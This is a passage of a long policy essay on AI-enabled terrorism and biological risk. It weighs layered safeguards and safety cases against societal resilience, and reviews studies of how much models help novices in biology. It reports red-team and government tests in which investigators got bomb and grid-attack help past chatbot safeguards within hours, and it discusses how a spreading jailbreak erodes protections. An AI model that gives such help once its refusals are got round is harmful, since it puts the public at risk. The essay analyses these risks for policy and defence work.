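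It is also hard to keep the layers independent, because attackers look for methods that get past all of them. Once a disguise that gets past every layer becomes known, more than 5 per cent of attackers will use it. The classifiers may share a weakness with the model because the same company trained them on similar examples. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes tests in which layered protections failed when attackers targeted each filter in turn. Layers of different kinds ought to do better, because a disguise that gets past three text filters doesn't help anyone pass an identity check.

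Bans also lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Filters lower the chance that each attempt succeeds, and identity checks stop a banned attacker from starting again under another name.

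### How a developer can argue that its safeguards suffice

In many industries, a firm that runs a dangerous system has to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for AI misuse. In the simpler kind, the developer shows that its model lacks the ability to help attackers. Once a model passes a capability threshold, the developer can no longer argue this and needs the second kind, which shows that its safeguards keep attackers from using that ability.

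Clymer and colleagues work out an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. They judge safeguards by the time needed to get around them, so a breakable safeguard can still be good if getting around it takes longer than most attackers are willing to spend.

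To measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents a route to catastrophe. A red team, people the developer pays to beat its safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how long this takes and grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the unguarded model's). When the system catches red-teamers, they keep their accounts so that they don't spend their days opening new ones. The developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban, which a separate team measures.

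Experts then estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work. The calculation is

expected harm a year = attempts a year × harm per success × average chance of success

The developer works this out once for a world without its model and once for a world with the guarded model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. If a set of answers takes 50 days to collect from an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards takes another 100, then an attacker has the same chance of success after 150 days as they would have had after 50 without the safeguards, and anyone who gives up before then has no chance.

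These numbers are invented, but they match the success rates in the earlier example. Ten people a year begin an attack that would kill 10,000 if it worked. Preparation takes 300 days without AI. One in 250 of those who finish preparing succeeds, with or without AI. Half of the attackers would persist for 50 days, one in ten for 150, and one in twenty for 300.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by the model |
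|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 300 | 5% | 0.002 | 20 | none |
| Unguarded model | 50 | 50% | 0.02 | 200 | 180 |
| Guarded model | 150 | 10% | 0.004 | 40 | 20 |
| Guarded model after a jailbreak spreads | 60 | 45% | 0.018 | 180 | 160 |

If the developer has promised to add no more than 50 expected deaths a year, it can release the guarded model but not the unguarded one. The last row shows that if somebody publishes a jailbreak that cuts the extra work from 100 days to 10, the safeguards lose almost all of their benefit even though they are still running.

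Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release. Their hypothetical developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains its filters every 24 hours. It also promises to correct the problem within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit, by restricting access if necessary. They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, but a simulation suggests it can be enough. With their example settings, the risk crossed the limit three months after a jailbreak defeated every safeguard, because attackers still needed months to finish their preparations.

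That delay protects people only when attacks are slow. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to make such a case for harm that takes only a few days or a few requests. This is a serious gap for cyberattacks, where AI can do much of the work faster than people can. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble those real attackers would make, which is harder to show when the same harm can be caused in many ways.

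The weakest input is how long attackers persist. In the example, one in ten would keep trying for 150 days. If the true figure were three in ten, the guarded model would add 100 expected deaths a year instead of 20 and would exceed the limit, even with the same model and safeguards. A red team can measure how long it takes to break a filter, but nobody can run an experiment to measure how long would-be mass murderers would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They recommend cautious assumptions but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

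### What recent tests found

Safeguards look weaker in independent tests than in developers' accounts, although these tests mostly cover conventional terrorism. For the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The organisation listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them. Each test was a single written request, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. Around a third of the responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary search would find.

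Safeguards were also uneven across subjects. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents, or running operations autonomously. Developers seem to have guarded against the questions they expected. The testers had an agent run comparable web searches to check whether the same help was already available online. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what those searches found, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

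Nobody in the pilot rephrased a question or tried twice, so a persistent attacker would probably get more help than the pilot recorded. The spread between the 27 models also matters more than their average, because an attacker can choose the most cooperative model that is capable enough. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. An open-weight model can therefore have good refusals at release, but anyone who downloads it can remove them.

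In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the capabilities and safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested the version that Moonshot was running as an online service. On average it completed 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop working attacks on software flaws. Moonshot published the weights four days after the assessment, so unlike the developers of the more capable American systems, it could no longer monitor or withdraw its model.

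The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the United States Congress, let its testers keep trying. In spring 2026 they posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and asked two of the systems about a bombing and the other two about an attack on the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four systems resisted to some extent, such as by refusing or removing information, but that the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts told the GAO the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

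Account monitoring did little to stop the investigators. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault.

The companies raised fair objections. Four trials are too few to compare the systems or draw statistical conclusions, and the investigators added outside sources and their own experience to the models' answers. Anthropic asked whether the models had offered any advantage over an internet search, and the GAO said measuring this was outside its remit. Some of the answers contained inaccurate maps or the wrong date for an event. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which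 generally refused more often or gave safer answers. But OpenAI ran that check itself, and repeating old requests can't show how the model would do against someone who adapts to its refusals.

Twelve hours is the kind of figure that Clymer and colleagues' method requires, and it is far too short to deter anyone prepared to spend two weeks on an attack. The result seems to conflict with Casper's view that a closed model with every safeguard in place is very secure, and that no known attack defeats the full set. The subject of the tests may explain part of the difference. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents the large developers, concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI. Home-made bombs aren't on that list, so developers may guard less carefully against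 questions about them. If so, the GAO's result is weak evidence of how well the filters on pandemic pathogens would hold. It does show that safeguards can be weak even when there are several layers of them. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update*, a summary of the 2025 international report, describes safeguards against misuse as improved but still fragile against sophisticated attacks.

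### The least protected capable model

On 15 October 2026, Casper and his colleagues published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. A pre-mortem is a study of a failure that has not happened yet. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two imagined scenarios. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he thinks the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He also thinks developers and governments are right to concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber attacks. He considers a major AI-enabled attack certain eventually, and the risk credible within months or a year or two, if not already.

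His prediction follows from the view that safeguards decide the outcome. If good safeguards work, attackers will succeed with models that lack them. The prediction would be wrong if attackers got decisive help from a closed model with the full set of safeguards. It can be properly tested only if someone defines "poor safeguards" before the attack, because afterwards any model that helped will look badly protected.

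Terrorists' behavior so far only partly supports the prediction. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that they had used major frontier systems, and Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI acted as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 different tools. Attackers seem to use whatever is convenient. As long as popular closed models will help with small attacks, few terrorists have a reason to look for anything else. That may change if the big providers tighten their safeguards, or if an attacker wants the kind of help those providers restrict most tightly.

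Open-weight models would be the obvious alternative. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026), they are likely to drive many of the risks that don't threaten humanity's existence, because they are highly effective, free and generally less scrutinized than the large developers' models. In June the American government in effect had Anthropic's closed models withdrawn, but a government can't do that with open-weight models.

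Critics conclude that the risk to everyone depends on the least protected capable model. If five developers guard their models well and a sixth does not, attackers will use the sixth. Each developer's safeguards then affect only whether attackers use its own model.

In the safety-case example, suppose that a free model without refusals appears. It is slightly weaker than the guarded model, so an attacker using it needs 60 days to prepare, compared with 50 if the guarded model had no safeguards. With 45 per cent of attackers persisting for 60 days, expected deaths rise to 180 a year even if the first developer keeps its safeguards. Preparing with the guarded model still takes 150 days, so no sensible attacker would choose it, and it adds nothing to the risk. Its safety case therefore looks stronger than before when measured against the new baseline. The developer could even remove its safeguards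 and still keep its promise, because expected deaths would rise by 20 a year, from 180 to 200, and the promise allows an increase of 50.

One answer is that very few models are both capable and unprotected. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and during that time only the safeguards on the closed models keep the newest abilities from attackers. Very large models are also too big for home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people would have to use it through a company that rents out computing power. Such a company could check its customers and refuse to run models whose safeguards have been removed, which would restore some access control even though the weights are public. This would fail as soon as one company in a permissive country offered such a model to anyone with an account.

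The objection is also compatible with the central claim. In the example, capability is almost the same in the world with 40 expected deaths a year and the world with 180. The additional deaths come from an unguarded model, so safeguards still decide the outcome, but the decisive ones are those of the least careful developer. A careful company can control its own contribution to the risk, but it can't bring expected deaths down to 40 a year by itself. That would require rules that bind every developer with a sufficiently capable model, including those that publish their weights.

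## The view that society's resilience decides the outcome

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any government could maintain rules that bind every capable developer. They would rather protect likely targets, such as hospitals, power grids and widely used software, and tighten controls at the points where someone planning a biological attack has to buy materials. People who hold this view assume that some attackers will get capable models whatever happens, so they think the outcome depends on how many attacks a society stops and how well it recovers from the rest.

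### One point of control or many

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They think a model often can't recognise misuse because it sees only a small part of what the user is doing. Someone who wants to break into a company's systems by email might look up its employees on social media, choose the ones who reveal most about themselves, write each of them a persuasive message and then use the passwords some of them give away. A marketing department does much the same until the last step, so a model that refused to write persuasive emails in order to stop attackers would also fail marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and trained staff. They don't object to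 teaching models to refuse, which deters casual attackers.

The email example favors their argument, which is stronger for fraud and hacking than for biology. A request for help making a virus more contagious has far fewer innocent explanations than a request for an email. A provider that watches an account for weeks can also see much more than one message.

They also expect restrictions to weaken over time. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan note that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce those limits because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that controlling advanced chips can limit AI in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck, and they put the gap between the best models and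 those available to the public at a few months at most. Training also gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of at least $4.6 million for the computing that OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020, and notes that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs keep falling, a rule that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will apply to smaller and smaller firms, and perhaps one day to individuals.

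Restrictions can also fail all at once, through one theft of model weights or one discovery that makes training much cheaper. Under the invented figures from the first section, a society that has no countermeasures but limits useful AI help to one attacker in twenty can expect 0.0029 successful attacks a year. A society that lets half of all attackers get AI help but stops three-quarters of attacks can expect 0.0028. If somebody then publishes a model as good as the restricted ones, and half of the attackers in the first society get help too, that society can expect 0.011 successful attacks a year, while the second can still expect 0.0028.

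This assumes that countermeasures stop the same share of attacks no matter how good the attackers' help is. That assumption would be false if attackers learned from a model how to get an order past DNA screening.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because limits on dangerous materials and equipment hinder terrorists no matter how they learned their methods. The same limits do apply, but AI could still increase the number of people who try to get past them. If screening misses one dangerous order in 100, ten times as many dangerous orders means ten times as many misses.

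### The reply to Thompson

Kapoor and Narayanan answer Thompson's case for extraordinary rules by identifying three features that make a government measure extraordinary. The first is that it restricts people because of an expected harm, before there is clear evidence of that harm. The second is that it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government stops a company from releasing a tool because a criminal might misuse it. The third is that it bypasses the ordinary process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

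Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call export controls on chips modest. But they think a government determined to keep dangerous capabilities from most people would have to go much further, by licensing models, restricting open weights and limiting the public's access even to closed models. The American suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 seems to have had at least two of the marks. Officials acted on a reported jailbreak, before any known catastrophe, and the burden fell on the company and its foreign customers.

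Kapoor and Narayanan draw their historical warning from encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention an opposite case, in which the country accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. The encryption case is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of harm, but it is a poor guide to pathogens because encryption software could not be used to start a pandemic.

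They answer Thompson's worry about unforeseen dangers by saying that resilience helps regardless of when or where the harm occurs. That is true of general capacities, such as spare hospital beds, offline backups and agencies that can act quickly, but less true of vaccines and software patches, which people can make only once they know the specific threat.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. They concede that this argument, their best known, offers no reassurance about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything. The defenders are hospitals, utilities and government departments, the kind of organisations that Kapoor and Narayanan say adopt new technology most slowly because mistakes there are dangerous. If their argument about the economy is right, many attackers will have the new tools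 well before many defenders do.

Most of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are hard to object to. They want more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and encouragement for defenders to use AI, and they expect these measures to help however AI develops. They are more cautious about promoting open releases of models and making AI widely available for defence, since these steps could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A more immediate drawback of open releases is that attackers get the same models. Promoting them means accepting that a larger share of attackers will have AI help, in the hope that defenders gain more. Someone could reject open releases for this reason and still accept the rest of the case for resilience.

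### How adaptation works

Bernardi and colleagues make the idea more exact by defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They break the path to harm into five steps: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and access controls act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the wider damage.

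One of their examples is a terrorist group that attacks critical infrastructure with AI.

| Step | What happens | What society can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | AI helps a small group attack a power grid or a hospital's computers | Avoidance: agree with other countries to track and prosecute such groups, and get better at spotting intruders |
| Initial harm | Systems go down, suffer lasting damage or lose data | Defence: use AI to find and patch flaws first, and share warnings between operators |
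| Impact | People die, the economy suffers, and states may come into conflict | Remedy: keep backup power in hospitals, rehearse restarting the grid, compensate victims |

In the simple model, avoidance mostly reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the share that succeed, and remedies reduce the harm from each success.

Avoidance looks weakest in this example. The threat of prison deters only people who fear it, and Bernardi and colleagues say that small groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they have less reason to fear retaliation. Remedies look stronger, since a hospital with its own generators can keep patients alive through a blackout whether a terrorist, a hostile state or a storm caused it. Compensation spreads the financial loss but cannot undo deaths. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how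 well each would work.

A society also has to choose the right measures and keep them up to date, which Bernardi and colleagues describe as a cycle of three steps. The first step is to identify and assess the risk. For the attack on infrastructure, officials could use reports of large training runs to learn what sort of model is coming, tests before release to learn what it can do, usage figures to learn where people are using it, and incident reports to learn what has already gone wrong. They can also act on a forecast. American research agencies paid for work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread.

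Next, researchers look for possible responses and compare their costs, benefits and side effects on legitimate activity. They might ask whether spending a million dollars on patches for water utilities would save more lives than spending it on generators for hospitals. Sometimes the best response hasn't been invented yet, as the airbag hadn't when cars first became dangerous.

Then somebody has to put the chosen measures in place, check whether they work, and repeat the process for the risk that remains. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because people in government, industry and universities must share an understanding of the problem, institutions need money and skill, and countries may have to act together. Decades passed, for example, between the discovery that smoking kills and serious measures against it.

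Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses road deaths to show that the cycle can work. From about 1970, seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving reduced deaths even though the number of vehicles kept rising.

But road safety improved after many separate accidents, each small enough for society to survive and learn from. A pandemic might do most of its damage before society has had time to learn and adapt even once. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, warning that some harm may become permanent if it goes unchecked even temporarily. They therefore want adaptation alongside safeguards, and they recommend that companies release models in stages to give society more time. They are much more favourable to restrictions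 than Narayanan and Kapoor are.

### Worms and bug-finding tools

Kapoor and Narayanan rest much of their case on the history of computer security. The internet made worms possible. These programs copy themselves from one computer to the next, and they did billions of dollars of damage. In response, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, delivered patches more reliably, and paid "bug bounties" to people who reported flaws, but nobody restricted access to computers.

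Kapoor and Narayanan's other example, which is closer to AI, is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download these tools, which have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Yet their main users were defenders, who paid for much of their development and knew their own systems better than any outsider did. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models, which add to these tools, should need extraordinary measures when the tools did not.

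The comparison holds best for large software companies. They have the source code, can run a new model on it before release, and can send a fix to millions of machines. Bengio and colleagues report Google's claim that its AI agent Big Sleep foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025.

The comparison with fuzzers holds less well for what unskilled attackers can now do. A fuzzer mostly shows that something is broken, and a person still has to work out how to turn the fault into an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* repeats Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. If that is typical, the model does the expert's work as well as the fuzzer's.

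IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that finding flaws was for years slow, manual and expensive, which suggests that superhuman tools had not already solved the problem. Through most of 2025, people reported AI-discovered flaws only in single or double digits. Then Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Defenders gain from these discoveries only if someone writes the patches and someone else installs them. A large number of newly discovered flaws could leave power and water systems that are patched slowly worse off, even as browsers get safer.

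Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier change caused harm. They say worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think it plausible that government action would have reduced the harm. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they call Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes to help defenders important but insufficient.

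This admission matters more for catastrophic misuse than for ordinary hacking. The owners of a shopping site that is knocked offline for a day can restore it and learn from the attack. The history shows that a society can recover from a period in which attackers have the advantage, provided that no single attack during it is too large to recover from.

Biology is the hardest case for the comparison, because protection against a virus can't be sent to everyone overnight like a software patch. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker has many more steps to complete, and that governments can act on those steps now by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. This is a reasonable case for stopping attacks early, but it barely addresses what happens once a contagious pathogen has been released. Bengio and colleagues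 cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

### Untested measures and a national strategy

Supporters of resilience have good arguments but little direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Some measures are fairly mature, such as plans for responding to a cyberattack. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence of how well they work against harm from AI, and the examples come from older dangers. Protecting one system may also achieve little if the systems around it fail. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

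The sums dedicated to AI resilience are small. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded grants for protecting societal systems of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in all, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund of $2 million. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes it will support. These figures understate how much societies spend on resilience, because they leave out ordinary spending on public health and computer security, which also protects people against AI-assisted attacks, but they do suggest that few funders have yet paid for research into what AI changes.

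One way to get governments to spend more is to appeal to self-interest. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a July 2026 paper from the American research organisation RAND, Brian Jackson argues that countries compete over the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the losses from its accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gets advanced AI later but suffers less harm from it could end up better off than one that gets it earlier.

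Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower than the winner's. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 90 and the runner-up 85.5, so the winner gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5. A runner-up that started three years late would catch up just under seven years after starting. If the winner's costs were 102, it would lose 2 a year, while the runner-up, with costs of 96.9, would still gain 3.1. The result depends on costs staying constant and on resilience being able to lower them by 5 per cent, which Jackson assumes for illustration.

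Jackson finds that the United States, China and the European Union all mention AI risks in their strategies, but none treats skill in managing those risks as a source of national advantage. His recommendations start with individuals, who should keep some money where an AI agent can't reach it. He says firms should limit what agents may do and how fast, and plan for AI incidents as they plan for power cuts. Infrastructure operators should strengthen their computer security and keep a way to run without AI.

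Much of this concerns accidents, and the incidents Jackson considers fall well below a national or global catastrophe. He makes a strong case for defences against frequent, moderate harm. Some of these, such as manual controls for a power station, would also limit the damage from a deliberate attack. His argument is less useful for a pandemic, where a country gains little from suffering slightly less than its rivals.

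### Who will pay for it

The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that it needs thousands of organisations to act, and governments haven't paid for it even though experts have long asked them to. Bengio and colleagues say this is partly because the benefits spread across all of society, so each firm or agency that pays for a defence gets only a small share of them and spends too little. Jackson adds that, as researchers noticed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a business may not bother to protect itself if it expects trouble to reach it anyway through a careless supplier or customer.

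Resilience requires legislators to fund it, agencies to work together, and someone to pass warnings quickly to every school and clinic. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not known for doing these things well. Restrictions look attractive by comparison because the president can impose some of them alone and the burden falls mostly on the companies that build the models, which many people find fair. Even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action.

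They argue that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. They think a country that can pass laws, fund them and coordinate its agencies will also be safer from the next dangerous technology, whereas one that relies on restricting AI will have to start again with each new threat. They also warn that a government that neglects resilience now may later feel forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

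This is sensible advice, but it doesn't overcome the objection. If decades of vetoes and procedures have made a government slow, telling it to be faster won't protect anyone in the next two years. Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly reply that their opponents face the same problem. Keeping capable models out of most hands would require unprecedented cooperation between countries, and governments are hardly better at that than at buying generators for hospitals.

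The two approaches may also compete for the same money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on who can use advanced models may divert both from upgrading computer systems. But officials who take a dangerous model seriously enough to restrict it could equally become more willing to pay for defences against it.

Governments can start building resilience before they are good at every part of it. Bengio and colleagues list tools that give other people an incentive to do the work. A government can promise in advance to buy a vaccine or a security product if someone develops it, give tax credits for defensive work, or make firms liable for harm so that their insurers demand better protection. Liability is the least suited of these to catastrophic misuse, because a firm can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the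 firm is worth. An advance promise to buy works only if companies believe that the government will still want the product, and still have the money for it, when it is ready.

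## What biology studies show about capabilities and safeguards

Several biology studies have tried to estimate how much danger AI adds and how much of it safeguards could remove. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained particular abilities.

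The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year. If AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median rose to 1.5 per cent. The generalists gave similar answers. On these estimates, AI with that ability could multiply the risk by five, as people who stress capabilities would expect.

### How much safeguards might remove

The same experts thought that precautions could undo most of the increase. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if, in addition, the most advanced models had to have closed weights, developers protected them against jailbreaks, and the major economies made DNA synthesis companies screen customers and orders. The measures would therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI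 had added to the baseline of 0.3 per cent, or about 89 per cent of the increase.

This can't settle the argument between safeguards and resilience, because the package contains both. Closed weights and jailbreak protection are safeguards, while DNA screening is a resilience measure. The package is also only partly in place. No rule keeps the weights of capable models closed, and anyone has been able to download Kimi K3 since July 2026. Screening has advanced, however, as the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

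The median can also fall a long way when most experts think precautions would help only a little. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.5, 1.25 and 5 per cent without precautions, and at 0.4, 0.3 and 4.5 per cent with them. The median falls from 1.25 to 0.4, as in the survey, but two of the three experts think the precautions would remove a fifth of the risk or less.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has seen an AI-assisted epidemic, with or without safeguards, so the experts had nothing to check their estimates against. They could all make the same mistake, and most did when they expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the non-profit organisation that developed the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

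Taken literally, the survey would then imply a risk of 1.5 per cent for 2028. But perhaps the test was easier for AI, or less closely tied to real danger, than the experts had assumed. A later survey gives some support to this second explanation. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 experts and forecasters some months after o3 had reached that level (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two panels were different, but the second panel didn't take a passed test to mean a fivefold rise in risk.

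### Written tests and novice users

In 2024 the published evidence mostly favoured those who doubted that AI increased the risk of biological attacks. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early experiments and concluded that they did not support the popular fears. In the first experiment, students used chatbots to plan a biological attack, but no group worked with the internet alone, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. RAND and OpenAI later ran studies that included an internet-only group, with 45 and 100 participants, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using AI. Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that none of these experiments went beyond planning an attack.

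Models have since become much better at written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the 2025 survey asked about, has 322 questions on experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

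AI agents can now do some of the work too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests them on multi-step biology tasks that require software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate demonstration, a model wrote a program for a laboratory robot, which then successfully joined pieces of DNA. Such a robot could one day make up for a novice's lack of practice, although the novice would still need access to one.

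Some researchers think models are already dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for synthesising viruses and bacteria. Brent and McKelvey conclude in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. For that to be true, the guidance must be good, and the user must also be able to understand it and carry it out.

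Novices often do worse with a model's help than the model does on its own. Those who took the virology test with AI scored 28 per cent, which was better than the experts but about half what the latest models scored alone. Some of this gap may be due to improvements in the models since the novices took the test. But novices may also ask the wrong questions, or reject correct answers because they can't judge them.

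Even so, AI helps novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. The paper also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and spot mistakes.

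### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some dangerous requests.

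The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could try as often as they liked, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
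| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the group with AI did worse by only one person, a difference that could easily be chance. AI seems to have helped with growing cells. The difference on that task just missed statistical significance among everyone who started but reached it among regular attenders. People with AI also finished the task about six days sooner.

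So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed even a large benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time, so a null result is weak evidence that AI gives no help.

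The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core. This analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers also had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

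Modest gains at several stages can multiply into a larger one. If AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete each core task, and the tasks were independent, the novice would be 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. The main result shows no such gain, since fewer people completed all three with AI than without it. But its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without AI, so the study could have missed a large part of such a gain.

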